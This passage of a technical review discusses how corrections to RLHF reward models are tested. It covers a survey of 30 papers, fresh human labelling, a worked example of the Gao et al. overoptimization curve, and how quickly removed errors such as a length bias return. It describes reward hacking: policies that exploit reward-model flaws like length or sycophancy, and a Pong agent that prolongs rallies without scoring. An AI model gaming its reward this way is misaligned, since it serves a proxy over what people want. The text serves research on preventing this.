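### Testing the policy that results

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measurements of the trained policies' answers can distinguish the outcomes. This is because the outcomes are defined by changes in the policies' average quality and features, which averages over their answers measure directly. The comparison requires two policies, one trained on the original reward model and one on the corrected model. Best-of-N selection takes less compute and can replace this training, because picking high-scoring answers also moves the output towards whatever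 the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting policies of different origin, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy regardless of which of these the correction targets.

True quality is hard to measure in open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answers. Baldo and colleagues had to use language models as judges, which may share some of the reward model's errors. The method also finds only substitutions onto features that somebody thought to track, and an average can miss a change that makes some answers much worse and others better.

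Published work rarely includes all of these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting such errors. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 report that true quality rose under policy training or selection, but they do not track enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 do not measure how the correction affected a policy's quality. Some of these corrections may well have worked, but the papers lack the evidence to show it.

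### New human labels during training

Collecting fresh comparisons while the policy trains is an older approach to the same problem, because it labels the kinds of answer the policy currently produces. Christiano and colleagues did this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in 2017. When they instead collected every comparison at the start, the comparisons captured only part of what people wanted, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless rallies.

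Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, estimated how much repeated labelling could help. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy trained on a small model moved away from its starting point, its true score followed the curve

true score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the distance moved (the square root of a standard measure of difference between two policies), and a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises and then falls. Suppose the policy covers the same distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model that follows the same curve. Each round contributes (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)), so the total is d × (a − b log d + b log k).

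With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score under a single reward model peaks at 1.8 at a distance of about 4.5, then falls to 0.8 at a distance of 10. Covering the same distance of 10 in four rounds, each with a new reward model, gives 6.3. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the original was around the starting policy. Fresh labels also repeat any error the labellers make, so if people in a hurry favour long answers, they will do so in every round.

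Developers of some systems, including *CharacterFlywheel*, still refresh their reward models with human data. Dynalize also follows the policy, but it uses habits that a language model finds instead of human labels. Baldo and colleagues argue that Dynalize costs less because it requires neither a new reward model nor a restart of policy training.

### Measuring how fast the old error comes back

Neither Baldo and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested a corrected reward model for rapid reacquisition, so their results do not show how quickly the old errors would return. The test compares how fast the corrected model relearns the flawed labels with how fast a new model learns them. The closest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' image classifiers, in which a new output layer trained on biased data relearned the bias almost in full.

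How quickly a corrected error returns should depend on the method of correction. Further training can quickly undo an edit to the output weights alone, as in the earlier two-layer example. If developers instead keep a full projection in place during further training, the output layer receives no signal along the removed direction. The network would then have to represent length in another direction before it could reward length again, which should take longer. In the smallest Skywork model, where other directions already represented length, the delay might be short.
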